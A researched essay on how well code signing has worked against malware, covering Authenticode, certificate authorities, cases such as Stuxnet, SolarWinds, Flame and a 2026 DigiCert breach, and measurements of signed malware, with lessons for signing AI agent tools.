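# The track record of code signing against malware and its lessons for agent tools

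## What a code signature proves and how it is checked

Code signing attaches a cryptographic signature to software so that a computer can check who released it and whether anyone has changed it since. Publishers sign Windows programs, drivers and phone apps this way, and some sign the packages that programmers download from public catalogues. Buyers of boxed software could rely on the brand and the shop, but a file from the internet comes with neither assurance, and someone may have altered it on the way. Malware authors learned to sign their programs too, so there are now some three decades of evidence on what signing does and doesn't stop. This evidence is newly useful because developers now propose to sign the tools that AI agents load.

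Most of the track record of code signing concerns Authenticode, Microsoft's code-signing standard for Windows programs. According to O'Reilly's *Microsoft’s Authenticode Technology*, Microsoft announced it in June 1996 alongside Internet Explorer 3.0 and ActiveX. ActiveX let a web page send a program to the visitor's computer and run it there. Microsoft designed Authenticode to reduce the danger by making publishers answerable for their code, but left the vetting of publishers to others. In *Digital Signature Inititiative*, Theodore (1996), the program manager in charge, told a mailing list of cryptography enthusiasts that companies outside the software business, such as VeriSign and GTE, would grant the certificates.

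In its launch announcement of 7 August, Microsoft (1996) said that Authenticode and VeriSign's certificates together would "protect against the spread of malicious code", and that vetting developers removed any worry about impostors. A certificate cost an individual $20 and a company $400. Twenty developers had signed code by that date, and a month later Microsoft (1996) counted more than 50 software companies that supported Authenticode.

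However, Microsoft's technical document *Introduction to Code Signing* states that Authenticode "cannot guarantee that signed code is safe to run". It bases the scheme on the premise that accountability deters people from distributing harmful code. Applicants for a certificate had to pledge not to distribute software that they knew, or should have known, contained viruses. The defence against malware was therefore indirect from the start, and it works only if the name on the certificate can be traced to a real person or company with something to lose.

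### From the publisher to the user

A small company that wants to offer a Windows installer for its bookkeeping software on its website starts by generating two linked keys. The private key, or signing key, makes signatures that the public key can check, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. Anyone who holds the signing key can sign as the company, so the industry's rules, the CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Code Signing Baseline Requirements* (2026), have since June 2023 required publishers to generate and keep it inside tamper-resistant hardware.

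The company then sends its public key to a certificate authority (CA), a business that checks publishers' identities. If the check succeeds, the CA issues a certificate, which is a signed statement that the public key belongs to the named publisher. For an ordinary certificate, the CA must confirm the company's legal identity and address, for instance with a government register or a reliable commercial database. It must also use an independently verified phone number or address to confirm that the applicant is authorized to apply. For an "extended validation" (EV) certificate, the CA must establish that the company legally exists, does business at a physical address that isn't just a mail drop, and is actually operating. A second employee who didn't help collect the documents must then check them for discrepancies. Neither process includes inspecting the software. Because the certificate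 names a publisher and not a particular program, the company can use it to sign anything until it expires. Certificates issued since March 2026 are valid for at most 460 days.

To sign the installer, the company computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any of the hashed bytes change, and signs the hash with its private key. If *f* is the installer, *H* the hash function, and *sk* and *pk* the private and public keys, the signature is *s* = Sign(*sk*, *H*(*f*)). The company ships *f* with *s* and its certificate. A user's computer receives a file *f′*, hashes it, and accepts it only if Verify(*pk*, *H*(*f′*), *s*) succeeds.

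Authenticode stores the signature inside the signed file, so the hash must leave out the region that holds it. Microsoft's *MS13-098* (2013) describes how attackers exploited this. One software maker had put a download address in the unhashed region so that it could sign an installer once and distribute many variants. An attacker changed the address, and the installer downloaded and ran a different program while its signature still passed. Microsoft wrote a stricter check and planned to turn it on for everyone in June 2014. The check is still optional, and *Best Practices for SmartScreen AppRep* (2024), a text/plain post by a Microsoft employee who works on its Defender antivirus product, describes an Adobe installer that Windows treats as signed by default but as unsigned when the stricter check is on.

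The publisher then submits its signature to a timestamp authority, which adds the current time and signs the result with its own key. Without this timestamp, the signature would fail once the certificate expired, and users would see warnings on old but legitimate software. *Issued for Abuse* (Kozák, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) explains that a timestamped signature stays valid after that date if the publisher made it while the certificate was in force. A criminal who signs and timestamps malware therefore also has a signature that outlasts the certificate, unless the CA revokes the certificate.

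When the user runs the download, Windows extracts the signature, recomputes the file's hash and compares it with the signed one. It also follows the chain of certificates upward. A CA has signed the company's certificate, another CA may have signed that CA's certificate, and the chain must end at a "root" certificate that Microsoft has chosen to trust. A further check is whether the CA has since revoked, or withdrawn, the company's certificate. CAs publish revocations in two forms. A certificate revocation list is a file of revoked certificates, which the CA must reissue at least every seven days. The Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) lets a computer check one certificate at a time, and the CA/Browser Forum lets each CA decide whether to offer it. The Forum's rules give a CA 24 hours to revoke a certificate once it has evidence of a stolen key or reasonable assurance that someone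 used the certificate to sign malicious code. The CA also sets an effective revocation date, and signatures with an earlier timestamp stay valid.

If every check passes, the user sees the publisher's name. If the file has no signature, a broken one, or one whose chain ends at an unknown root, the user sees an unknown-publisher warning, which they can usually click past.

### What a valid signature establishes

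A valid signature shows that someone able to use the signing key signed the hashed bytes of this file, and that a trusted CA had tied the key to the name shown on the screen. Microsoft said in 2013 that a valid signature also proves the named company signed the program, but this is true only if the CA identified the right party and the company kept everyone else away from its key. Even then, the company may have signed code it didn't write, since many firms sign each new build automatically and an intruder can insert code before that step.

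*Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*, a paper Zhao, Zhang and colleagues presented in 2026, sorts the ways of putting signatures on malware by what the victim sees. An attacker who copies a signature from another program, or signs under a home-made root certificate, normally triggers the "unknown developer" warning. An attacker who steals a publisher's signing key, or obtains a certificate in the name of a real or invented company, gets the same "verified developer" display as an honest firm. In these last three cases the cryptography works correctly but the link between the key and the name has failed, and Windows cannot detect this from the file.

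A signature that correctly names the publisher does not show that the code is harmless either. Microsoft's guidance for developers gives the example of an imaginary publisher called Bad-Guys-R-Us, whose signature would be genuine. Makers of potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) are a similar, real case. PUPs are adware, bundlers and similar software that people do not want but that does less damage than malware. A PUP maker can be a registered company and sign under its own name.

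### Reputation as a separate judgement

Because malicious code can carry a genuine signature, Microsoft uses a second system, SmartScreen, to check the reputation of a file and its signer. When a user runs a program that came from the internet, Windows sends the file's hash and certificate details to a Microsoft service. If the service returns "known good", the program runs without a prompt. If it returns "known bad", Windows blocks the program with a red dialog. If it returns "unknown", or if Windows can't reach the service, the user gets a prompt.

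A valid signature is not enough for a program to be trusted. Microsoft tells developers that a newly signed program may trigger warnings for several weeks, until it has hundreds of clean installations. Every update changes a program's hash, so an unsigned program has to build its reputation again each time, while a signed one can draw on the history of its certificate. This gives criminals a reason to want certificates with a clean history. Kozák and colleagues describe how they can create one by signing benign programs and getting them onto many computers, before signing malware with the same certificate.

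From about 2013 to 2019, according to text/plain, anything signed with an EV certificate received a positive SmartScreen reputation by default. Microsoft has since ended this, and says that paying extra for an EV certificate solely to avoid SmartScreen warnings no longer makes sense. Older studies that describe the default were right when they appeared, but EV certificates are now worth less to malware authors because it has ended.

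### Whose key counts

Every signing system needs a rule for which keys to trust. For ordinary Windows programs, Microsoft trusts many certificate authorities (CAs), and any of them can vouch for any publisher. An impostor rejected by one CA can try another, so the system is about as strict as its most lenient CA. CAs check applicants but seldom see what those applicants later sign. Unsigned programs can also run after a warning, which leaves much of the decision to the user.

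On other platforms, a single owner decides which signatures are accepted. Apple signs the apps in its App Store itself. On the Mac, it also issues the certificates that developers use to sign apps they distribute on their own (The Eclectic Light Company, *Is that signing certificate still valid?*, 2026). The iPhone is stricter and refuses code whose signature does not lead back to Apple. Since 2016, Windows 10 and its successors have required Microsoft's own signature on new drivers, the programs that run inside the core of Windows, with exceptions for some older certificates and upgraded machines. An owner that signs software itself can scan or review it first, so the signature can convey a judgement about the code as well as a name. That judgement can be wrong, and there are documented mistakes with both drivers and phone apps.

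Android's original design did not rely on an outside party to vouch for developers. Developers create their own key pair and certificate, and can put any name in the certificate because no CA checks it. The phone records which key signed an app when the user first installs it, and then accepts updates only from that key or a successor that the old key has endorsed. This proves that whoever made version 2 had the key behind version 1. It doesn't show that version 1 is trustworthy, so a fake banking app with its own key passes the check as easily as the real one. The check still stops a stranger from replacing an installed app with a doctored update, without anyone having to judge identities.

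### Agent tools

An AI agent is a language model set up to carry out tasks by using other programs. Many agents reach those programs through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that the AI company Anthropic published in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools over this protocol, such as one to search a mailbox and another to send a message. The server may run on the user's machine or on somebody else's. For each tool, it supplies a tool definition, which contains a name, a description in ordinary language and the input format. The model reads the description to decide when and how to use the tool, so the wording can steer the agent before any of the tool's code has run.

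An agent skill is a folder of prose instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task such as filling in a particular kind of form. Users commonly get skills and MCP servers from registries, public catalogues from which a single command downloads and installs a package. Many MCP servers are on npm and PyPI, the large registries for JavaScript and Python, which are older than AI agents.

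Two newer mechanisms on these registries do part of what a publisher's certificate does on Windows. A provenance attestation is a signed record of the source repository and build process that produced a package. It lets a user trace the package back to its source code, though that code may still be malicious. Trusted publishing replaces the stored password or token that developers used to upload releases, which a thief could copy to publish in the developer's name. The registry instead accepts releases from a named build workflow, which proves its identity each time with a new, short-lived credential. This leaves no long-lived secret to copy, but an intruder who gains control of the workflow can still publish through it.

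### What each kind of evidence can show

Case reports of single attacks show that a failure is possible and, when the investigators had good access, how it happened step by step. They are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, because victims publish only some cases.

How researchers gather malware limits what they can measure. Zhao and colleagues assembled 3,216,113 malicious Windows files that carried signatures. Such a collection can show which CAs issued the abused certificates and how the abusers' methods changed, but not what share of all malware is signed, because it contains only signed files. It also leaves out malware that antivirus engines missed, and a valid signature helps malware evade detection.

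Platform histories, such as Microsoft's takeover of driver signing, come closest to a before-and-after comparison. But platform owners tend to change several defences at once, so it is hard to credit the result to any one of them. Experiments and usage data provide evidence about the recipient's side, especially the verification rate, which is the share of installations in which the recipient's software checks the signature and acts on the result. This rate matters because an unchecked signature gives no protection, even if the publisher guarded the key carefully.

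The 2026 incidents are the most direct evidence because they involve agent tools themselves, but the evidence is also the most limited, since it covers a short period and includes only attacks that someone noticed. None of these sources count the attacks that code signing deterred, although Microsoft's case in 1996 rested on deterrence. An attacker who gave up because he could not get a certificate leaves no file to collect and no incident to report.

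## Case reports: stolen keys, hijacked builds and breached issuers

Malware can carry a signature that passes every check in Windows for four reasons. The attacker may have obtained the publisher's signing key, or control of a machine that uses it. The attacker may have secretly altered the program before the publisher signed it. The certificate authority may have given a certificate to the wrong person. Or the cryptography may have a flaw that lets an attacker forge a signature without anyone's key. Each failure calls for a different defence. Tamper-resistant hardware, for example, makes a key harder to steal but doesn't stop a company from signing a program that someone else has altered.

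Investigators have described five attacks in enough detail to show what failed. Attackers compromised signing keys in the Stuxnet and Bit9 cases, the build process at SolarWinds, and the certificate issuer in the DigiCert case. Flame exploited a weak hash algorithm.

### The key: Stuxnet and Bit9

Stuxnet was a worm (a program that copies itself from computer to computer) built to sabotage industrial equipment that ran on Siemens controllers. By late September 2010, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet dossier*, it had infected about 100,000 computers, some 60% of them in Iran. Part of the worm ran as Windows drivers. The US cybersecurity agency CISA named two, a file system driver and one that injected code into other programs. Both carried the signature of Realtek Semiconductor, a Taiwanese chip maker.

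The earliest sample of the worm dates from June 2009, and its drivers are unsigned. Symantec dates the signing to 25 January 2010, while Chappell's *The MRXCLS.SYS Malware Loader* dates it to the following day. Chappell notes that one of the two drivers was apparently built a year earlier, in January 2009, and writes that he would not be surprised if the signing had to wait until a stolen certificate was available.

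It is hard to say how much the signature helped. Symantec thought the attackers wanted it to avoid suspicion, and CISA found that Windows displayed no warning when the drivers were installed. Symantec also traced about 12,000 infections to their origin, and 69% of them came from a variant of March 2010, after the signing. This jump in infections is poor evidence for the value of a signature, because that variant was also the first to exploit a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files, which let it spread from a USB stick without the user starting anything. In addition, Symantec had recovered few samples of the 2009 version.

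VirusBlokAda, an antivirus company in Belarus, reported the worm on 17 June 2010, 143 days after the signing. VeriSign, the CA that had issued Realtek's certificate, revoked it on 16 July, 29 days after the report. The certificate had already expired in June, but Windows still gave no warning, as expected with a timestamped signature.

The day after the revocation, the security company ESET identified another Stuxnet driver. Bureau (2010), in *Win32/Stuxnet signed binaries*, reported that it was signed with a certificate belonging to a second Taiwanese hardware company, JMicron Technology. The driver was compiled on 14 July, two days before VeriSign revoked the first certificate, which suggests that the attackers weren't responding to the revocation. They may have switched certificates because of the publicity, since VirusBlokAda had reported the malware four weeks earlier. Bureau left open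 whether they did, or whether they had been using different certificates in different attacks all along. Either way, they had access to a second publisher's key, so losing the first did little to hinder them. VeriSign revoked JMicron's certificate on 22 July 2010. F-Secure noted that it was valid until 25 July 2012, so without ESET's discovery the attackers might have used it for two more years.

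The public evidence doesn't show how the attackers got the keys. Both companies had offices in the same science park in Hsinchu, so Symantec speculated that somebody had entered the premises and taken the keys. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions*, from the antivirus company Kaspersky, lists an insider and a password-stealing trojan as possibilities. Bureau added that the attackers might have bought the keys from whoever stole them. These explanations call for different precautions, from door locks to malware scans.

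Revocation did little to protect computers that the worm reached afterwards. Securelist reported that a driver signed before the revocation would still load without any warning, and that the attackers had lost only the ability to sign new ones. The rule exists to keep genuine drivers working, as it did for Realtek's and JMicron's customers. Some versions of Windows seem to have enforced revocation even less strictly. Kelm (2010), in *Re*, a reply on a cryptography mailing list, confirmed on 28 July that Windows XP with its latest service pack still treated the Realtek certificate as valid, twelve days after VeriSign had revoked it. He added that one Stuxnet variant had installed a file even though its Realtek signature was invalid from the start.

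The second theft of signing power hit Bit9, an American security vendor whose customers relied far more heavily on its signature. Bit9 sold software that let a computer run only approved programs, a stricter defence than antivirus scanning, which blocks only what it recognizes as bad. The software treated programs signed by Bit9 as approved.

In February 2013, Bit9 told its customers that intruders had gained access to one of its code-signing certificates and used it to sign malware. The company had failed to install its own product on a handful of its computers. In a later account, it dated the break-in to July 2012, traced it to a flaw in an internet-facing web server, and counted 32 malicious files with its signature. Three customers had found such malware on their networks. Bit9 had the certificate revoked, obtained a new one, and prepared a product update to block anything illegitimately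 signed with the old one.

Three customers is few beside Stuxnet's 100,000 computers, but the count is a poor measure of how serious the attack was. On an ordinary PC in 2012, a stolen signature let malware avoid a warning that many people would have clicked past anyway. On a computer protected by Bit9, it got the same malware through a barrier that would otherwise have stopped it. An attacker targeting one well-defended company therefore had good reason to break into its security supplier first. A signing key becomes more worth stealing as systems permit more on the strength of its signature alone.

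### The build: SolarWinds

SolarWinds, a Texan software company, sells Orion, a program that companies and government agencies use to monitor their networks. On 13 December 2020, the security company FireEye reported that several Orion updates contained a backdoor, a hidden means of remote access. SolarWinds had signed those updates with its own key and offered them on its website, so the attackers had not needed to steal the key.

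CrowdStrike, a security company that helped SolarWinds investigate, published an account of the method in January 2021. The attackers had put a small piece of malware on the build server, which compiles programmers' source code into the program that customers install. When a build of Orion started, the malware replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, then restored the original after the compiler had run. SolarWinds then signed the backdoored program as it would any other release.

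The attackers took care not to break the build, since a failure would have brought a programmer to look. Before replacing a source file, their malware checked that it was one they knew, so that the replacement would compile. Anyone who reviewed Orion's source code in the company's repository would have found nothing wrong, because the backdoor was in the source only during the minutes of compilation. Customers who checked the signature on their update correctly concluded that it came from SolarWinds and had not changed since it was signed.

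SolarWinds distributed the poisoned updates from March to June 2020, and the backdoor circulated for about nine months before anyone reported it. FireEye, a SolarWinds customer, found it while investigating a breach of its own network. SolarWinds estimated that up to 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. The attackers, whom the US government identified as Russia's foreign intelligence service, used the backdoor to break further into only a small fraction of these customers' networks. In February 2021 the White House put the number of these deeper breaches at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

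SolarWinds released clean versions and replaced its signing certificate early in 2021. The old certificate had also signed legitimate programs, so SolarWinds had to sign those again and customers had to reinstall them. Stricter identity checks would not have prevented the attack, because the CA had identified SolarWinds correctly. Better storage for the key would not have prevented it either. Building the same source code again on a separate, clean computer could have exposed the attack, because the two programs would have differed. That only works if the build process gives identical output every time, which takes deliberate effort for most software. Attackers have since used hijacked builds against other targets, including public package registries in 2026.

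### The algorithm: Flame

Flame was a large spyware program that Kaspersky, a university laboratory in Budapest and Iran's computer emergency team made public in May 2012. It had mostly infected computers in the Middle East. It spread partly by posing as Windows Update. An infected computer instructed others on the same local network to send their web traffic through it. When one of them requested updates from Microsoft, the infected computer supplied a program that installed Flame. Windows accepted this program because it appeared to be signed by Microsoft.

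The forgery began with a minor Microsoft service that issued certificates to companies so that they could license remote-desktop connections. These certificates chained to a Microsoft root, and Microsoft had failed to block their use for signing code. Windows XP would have accepted a program that a customer signed with an unmodified certificate. Windows Vista and later versions would have rejected it because the certificate contained a field marked as critical that they could not process. To attack newer computers as well, Flame's makers needed a certificate without that field, which Microsoft's service would not issue.

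They got around this by exploiting MD5, the hash function the service used when signing certificates. A CA signs a certificate's hash rather than the certificate itself, so the signature is equally valid for any other certificate with the same hash. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two inputs with the same hash. But by 2007, researchers had shown how to choose two different beginnings and calculate filler for each so that both results had the same MD5 hash. Flame's makers could therefore prepare a harmless licensing certificate and, with the same hash, a code-signing certificate that lacked the troublesome field. They had Microsoft's service sign the harmless one and copied the signature to the other.

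The attack was difficult in practice because the CA chooses part of *c*. The service added a serial number and a validity period when it received the request, and the serial number depended on the time to the millisecond. The attackers had to predict both, and if a request arrived slightly early or late, the whole calculation was useless. They probably needed many attempts. Marc Stevens, a Dutch cryptographer who had helped to develop the published attack on MD5, examined the forged certificate and found that the attackers had used their own variant, which suggests they employed skilled cryptographers.

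Flame is the only one of the five cases in which the cryptography failed, and Microsoft had been warned of the weakness. In December 2008, Stevens and others publicly used MD5 collisions to forge a CA's certificate, and Microsoft issued an advisory the same month. Flame's forged certificate dates from 2010. On 3 June 2012, within a week of the first public reports, Microsoft released an update that made Windows distrust three of Microsoft's own intermediate certificates. If it had revoked only the forged certificate, the attackers could have made another by the same method. Microsoft also stopped the licensing service from issuing certificates that could sign code, and gave Windows Update its own certificate chain that nothing else used.

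### The issuer: DigiCert

On 2 April 2026, somebody posing as a customer opened a chat with the support team of DigiCert, a CA based in Utah, and sent a ZIP file that supposedly contained a screenshot. The file held malware in a Windows screensaver, which is an ordinary program with a different file extension. Security software blocked it four times, but the agent kept trying because support agents have to open customers' files to do their job, as Hackread's *Hackers Trick DigiCert Into Issuing Certificates Used to Sign Malware* explains. The fifth attempt infected the computer. DigiCert later described the attack in an incident report on a public tracker that Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, runs for CAs, and *DigiCert Misissuance via Support-Channel Compromise* (NewMaxx, 2026) paraphrases the report in detail.

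DigiCert's security staff found the infection the next day, contained it and concluded that the incident was over. They had missed a second analyst's computer, which the attacker had infected in the same way. The security sensor on that machine was "absent, degraded, or non-reporting", according to the report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *DigiCert breached via malicious screensaver file*. The first investigation never checked whether all the exposed employees had a working sensor.

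Neither computer could issue certificates, but support analysts could view a customer's account as the customer would, including the initialization codes for EV certificates that DigiCert had approved and the customer had not yet collected. Analysts couldn't place or manage orders this way. However, anyone with the code for an approved order could obtain the certificate. DigiCert's employees logged in with a method tied to their own devices, which normally stops someone who has only stolen a password. It didn't stop this intruder, who was working from the employee's device.

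The intruder could get a working certificate in a customer's name by redeeming that customer's initialization code, without stealing a signing key. Such a code normally lets the customer activate the hardware token that will hold its key, according to *Introducing CylindricalCanine* (Walton, 2026), an analysis by the security company Expel. The strict identity checks behind an EV certificate offered no protection, because DigiCert had presumably carried them out correctly on the real customer before the intruder redeemed the code. The industry's rule that keys must be kept in hardware didn't help either, because the intruder held this key from the start.

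Between 5 and 14 April, outsiders told DigiCert that they had found its certificates on malware. The support team first treated these reports as routine abuse complaints. On 14 April the security staff reopened the case and discovered the second computer. SecurityWeek's *DigiCert Revokes Certificates After Support Portal Hack* reports that DigiCert had identified and revoked 60 certificates by 17 April. It tied 27 to the attacker. Outside reports had led to 11 of these, and DigiCert found the other 16 itself. The intruder might have seen the codes for the remaining 33, and according to Help Net Security, DigiCert could not confirm that the customers controlled those certificates, so it revoked them as a precaution.

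DigiCert revoked each certificate within 24 hours of identifying it, but the intruder had up to fifteen days, from 2 to 17 April, to collect certificates and sign with them. DigiCert backdated every revocation to the day of issue, so an early timestamp could not keep any signature valid. It could do this because none of the 27 certificates had legitimate signatures worth preserving. Realtek's certificate did, which made the same approach impractical and benefited the worm's drivers.

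DigiCert told customers on 4 May, in *Certificate Management 05-04-2026* (2026), that "a limited number of code signing certificates were misissued and were quickly revoked". The company was more candid in its incident report, where it called itself "lucky" that a researcher had reported the misuse and kept talking to the support team, because the second computer might otherwise have gone unnoticed. It also admitted, in a passage that The Hacker News quotes, that its threat model had not covered an attacker reading the codes through a compromised analyst account. DigiCert has since hidden the codes from support staff who view a customer's account, restricted the types of file that people can send through support chat, and required further authentication for administrative work.

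Expel was among those who alerted DigiCert, and in July Expel's Walton attributed the break-in to a group he calls CylindricalCanine, part of a larger Chinese criminal organization known as GoldenEyeDog. The malware that infected DigiCert's support staff was the group's own modified version of a remote-control program whose source code has been public since 2008. The group then used the certificates to sign more of this malware. Walton connects the two names through shared tactics and encryption methods. In a second analysis, *Reading the certificate leaves*, Walton (2026) adds that the same hard-coded internet addresses appear in both the recent samples and GoldenEyeDog's malware from 2024. This is reasonable evidence that the same developers were at work, but it rests mainly on Expel's analysis of the malware, and DigiCert's report did not name a perpetrator.

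### Which attacks become case reports

Outsiders discovered the problem in at least four of the five cases. An antivirus company found Stuxnet, outside researchers found Flame, a customer found the SolarWinds backdoor, and people who collect malware samples found DigiCert's certificates on some of them. This pattern and the fifteen days at DigiCert suggest that publishers and CAs are bad at noticing their own failures. But a company that catches a thief early and on its own has little reason to disclose it, so the cases on record would overrepresent outside discovery even if most companies were vigilant.

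The amount of detail also depends on who has to report. CAs must follow rules set by Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Apple, which decide which roots to trust. *Certificate authority DigiCert reports data breach involving business customer info* (Greig, 2026) reported that these rules obliged DigiCert to disclose a breach in the summer of 2026, when intruders copied customers' identity documents from another DigiCert system but gained no power to issue certificates. No comparable account from Realtek or JMicron explains how their keys got out. Well-known victims also attract more investigation, as the chip maker NVIDIA did after thieves leaked its signing keys in 2022. Securelist already put the number of signed malicious programs in the tens of thousands in the month Stuxnet was discovered, but hardly any of them have a case report.

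The DigiCert theft was unusual even for the group behind it. The public database Cert Graveyard recorded 77 certificates on the group's malware between 2024 and August 2026. Walton believes the group normally buys its certificates from a criminal reseller, who obtains them from CAs in the names of little-known companies and also sells to Russian criminals. Expel became suspicious in April because the group departed from this habit. Its malware suddenly carried DigiCert certificates, some of them in the names of companies that had held genuine DigiCert certificates before. The group's usual purchases required no break-in, and none led to an incident report like DigiCert's.

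## How much malware is signed and where the signatures come from

The case reports don't show whether typical signed malware got its signature from a stolen key, a purchased certificate or somebody else's program. To find out, researchers have sorted large collections of malicious files by their signatures, and one group also followed the dealers who sell certificates to criminals. Most of this work relies on VirusTotal, which scans files with dozens of antivirus engines. Researchers count a file as malicious if enough engines flag it.

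### The signed share

*Certified PUP* (Kotzias, Matic and colleagues, 2015) examined 341,803 Windows programs that at least four antivirus engines had flagged. Most came from VirusShare, a public repository of malicious files, and they dated from 2006 to early 2015. About 42% were signed, but few of the signed files were malware in the strict sense. The researchers identified potentially unwanted programs (PUPs) by looking for words such as "adware" and "toolbar" in the engines' labels. They classed 88% of the signed files as PUPs when they judged each file by itself, and 95% when they judged related files as a group.

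A CA had issued the certificate on 99.8% of the signed PUPs, but on only 37% of the signed malware. The most common problem among the signed malware was a signature that didn't match the file, often because the malware writer had copied it from a legitimate program. Kotzias and colleagues concluded that CAs' identity checks somewhat hinder malware writers but not PUP makers. A PUP maker can get more certificates by setting up more companies. One adware operation, OutBrowse, used 40 companies in six countries to obtain 97 certificates from five CAs.

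The 42% is therefore a poor guide to how much malware is signed. The study's percentages imply that only about 9% of the files classed as malware carried any signature, and at most a few per cent were properly signed. Kozák and colleagues found a higher share of validly signed malware. Of the 188,421 malware files they found among submissions to VirusTotal between April and November 2017, 14,221 (7.5%) had a valid signature.

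It is hard to tell whether signing had become more common or the two groups had sampled different things. In the VirusShare batches that Kotzias and colleagues used, the signed share went from 2% in June 2012 to 90% in August 2014. A single PUP maker, Firseria, had produced 30% of the signed files in the study. A few busy adware companies can thus make signing look more common in malicious software generally. On this evidence, probably less than a tenth of malware carries a valid signature.

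### Stolen keys in the older malware

Two years later, in *Certified Malware*, Kim, Kwon and Dumitras asked how malware authors had obtained their signatures. They started with records from 10.9 million computers that ran Symantec's security products. About one in 67 of the files that Symantec's antivirus had detected carried a signer's name. After removing PUPs and keeping only files that at least 20 engines flagged as malicious, they had 325 signed malware files. Of these, 136 had a malformed signature, usually a copied one. The other 189 were properly signed, with 111 different certificates.

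Kim and colleagues could inspect every file by hand because they set a high threshold, but the sample size depended heavily on that choice. A threshold of ten engines would have given them 587 files, and a threshold of five would have given them 1,136. A strict threshold may also exclude some of the malware that benefited most from being signed.

Kim and colleagues traced the abuse to three weaknesses. Users' computers did too little with the result of a signature check, and some antivirus engines stopped detecting known ransomware once it carried a copied signature. Publishers protected their signing keys poorly. CAs issued certificates to people who lied about their identity. Poor checking by users' computers can't give malware a valid signature, so each of the 111 certificates must have involved a careless publisher or a deceived CA.

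To distinguish stolen keys from certificates that CAs had issued to criminals, the researchers looked at what else each certificate had signed. If it had signed harmless programs as well as malware, it probably belonged to an honest publisher whose key someone had stolen. If it had signed only malware, a criminal had probably obtained it directly from the CA. They attributed 72 certificates to stolen keys and 27 to CAs' failure to vet applicants properly. In 22 of those 27 cases, the criminal had used the name of a real company or person, such as a Korean delivery firm, and in the other five, a shell company. Three more certificates belonged to developers with infected computers, and nine remained unexplained.

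Kim and colleagues emailed 23 of the publishers and received eight replies, all from publishers who had used their certificates to sign their own harmless programs. Five hadn't known about the malware. One thought its key might have been stolen, because every developer in the company had access to the machines that stored it.

The three developers were infected with a virus called Induc, which altered compiler files for the Delphi programming language. Every program they then built contained the virus, and they unknowingly signed it, as SolarWinds later signed the backdoor in its own software. Symantec's records showed Induc on 93,016 computers, only 180 of which had a Delphi compiler. Kim and colleagues call this a 517-fold amplification, though it isn't clear how many of those computers had received a signed copy.

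### The largest collection

By 2019 the security company Chronicle thought that purchased certificates had become the main source of signatures on malware. Duo, another security company, reported that Chronicle had found 3,815 signed malware files among those uploaded to VirusTotal in the year to 7 May, counting only Windows programs that at least 15 antivirus engines flagged. Brandon Levene, Chronicle's head of applied intelligence, said that most of the signers were buying certificates in the name of newly created companies. Duo's report gives no figures for this claim, so it is best treated as an expert's impression of the files.

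Zhao and colleagues had far more material. Their 3.2 million signed files came mainly from a large security company, which had gathered them from its customers' computers and from exchanges with other vendors. At least three engines had flagged each file. The collection contained 43,286 certificates, and those on the malware included certificates from 46 CAs, issued to holders in 114 countries. About 1.9 million of the files were PUPs. The remaining 1,330,838 were malware, which Zhao and colleagues divided according to how the attacker had obtained the signature:

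| Source of the signature | Malware files | Certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Copied or malformed signature | 1,092,762 | 15,539 |
| Certificate from a home-made root | 9,872 | 7,989 |
| Public CA, stolen key | 7,010 | 238 |
| Public CA, identity of a real company or person | 2,933 | 184 |
| Public CA, invented identity | 1,071 | 114 |
| Public CA, cause unknown | 217,469 | 11,261 |

Copied signatures and home-made roots, which normally trigger a warning, together account for 83% of the signed malware. The four kinds of certificate from public CAs account for 228,206 files, or 17%. (The rows add up to slightly more than the total because some files have two signatures.) Among PUPs, by contrast, 89% had a certificate from a public CA.

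Zhao and colleagues also write that invalid signatures, their term for copied and malformed ones, "accounted for 89.5%", without saying of what. In their table, such signatures make up 82% of the signed malware, 40% of all the signed files and about 48% of the certificates. None of these matches 89.5%, so 82% is the safer figure for malware.

Copied signatures are presumably so common because they cost nothing and sometimes work. In five cases, Zhao and colleagues found the same program first with a forged signature and later, after VirusTotal's engines had detected it, with a valid one. The developers of these programs seem to have tried the free method before the expensive one.

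### What is known about the causes

The table gives a cause for only 536 of the 11,797 public-CA certificates found on malware. With certificates found on PUPs included, it gives a cause for 602 of 23,252, or 2.6%. Any conclusion from this study about stolen keys versus fraudulent identities is based on those 602 certificates.

Zhao and colleagues inferred the causes from the reason codes that CAs can publish when they revoke certificates. They read "key compromise" as a stolen key and "privilege withdrawn" as a certificate obtained by fraud. In cases of fraud, they looked up the holder in OpenCorporates, a large database of company registrations. They assumed that the attacker had used a real company's identity if the company was listed and an invented identity if it was not. They then gave the same label to other malware-signing certificates with the same key or nearly the same name, which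 added 287 certificates.

Each step can introduce errors. OpenCorporates lacked about a tenth of the companies in a check of 50, so some of the supposedly invented firms may be real. The reason codes are more worrying, because Kotzias and colleagues found that only two CAs, Thawte and VeriSign, ever gave "key compromise" as a reason, and that they gave it even for certificates they had probably issued to criminals. One large PUP maker had dozens of revoked certificates, and no company loses that many keys. Kotzias and colleagues called the reason field "currently not useful". Zhao and colleagues reply that industry rules now require CAs to investigate abuse and record the cause, and that CAs give specific reasons more often than they used to. These changes may make recent labels reliable, but they don't help with older ones.

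The certificates with a known cause aren't a random sample, because a CA has to notice the abuse before it can give a reason for revoking. In Kim and colleagues' sample, CAs had revoked 15% of the certificates with stolen keys, 41% of those issued to impostors and 80% of those issued to shell companies. If CAs still behave this way, a sample drawn from revoked certificates contains too few stolen keys. Misuse of the "key compromise" revocation code makes stolen keys look more common than they are, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

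Zhao and colleagues also report four times as many files signed with stolen keys or fraudulently obtained certificates in 2017–2023 as in the previous seven years. But 78% of the malware with a trustworthy timestamp was signed after 2017, as was 88% of the legitimate software they collected for comparison. The increase could therefore reflect how recent most of the samples are and the general growth of code signing as much as any change in criminals' habits.

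### The dealers

Kozák and colleagues searched 28 internet forums, four general black markets and dozens of specialized sites, in English and Russian, and found four dealers in code-signing certificates. All four claimed that a CA had recently issued their certificates, that the certificates were not stolen, and that they sold each one to a single customer. Some replaced a certificate once, free or cheaply, if antivirus companies blacklisted it too soon. The dealers were not much worried about revocation, which they said usually "takes ages".

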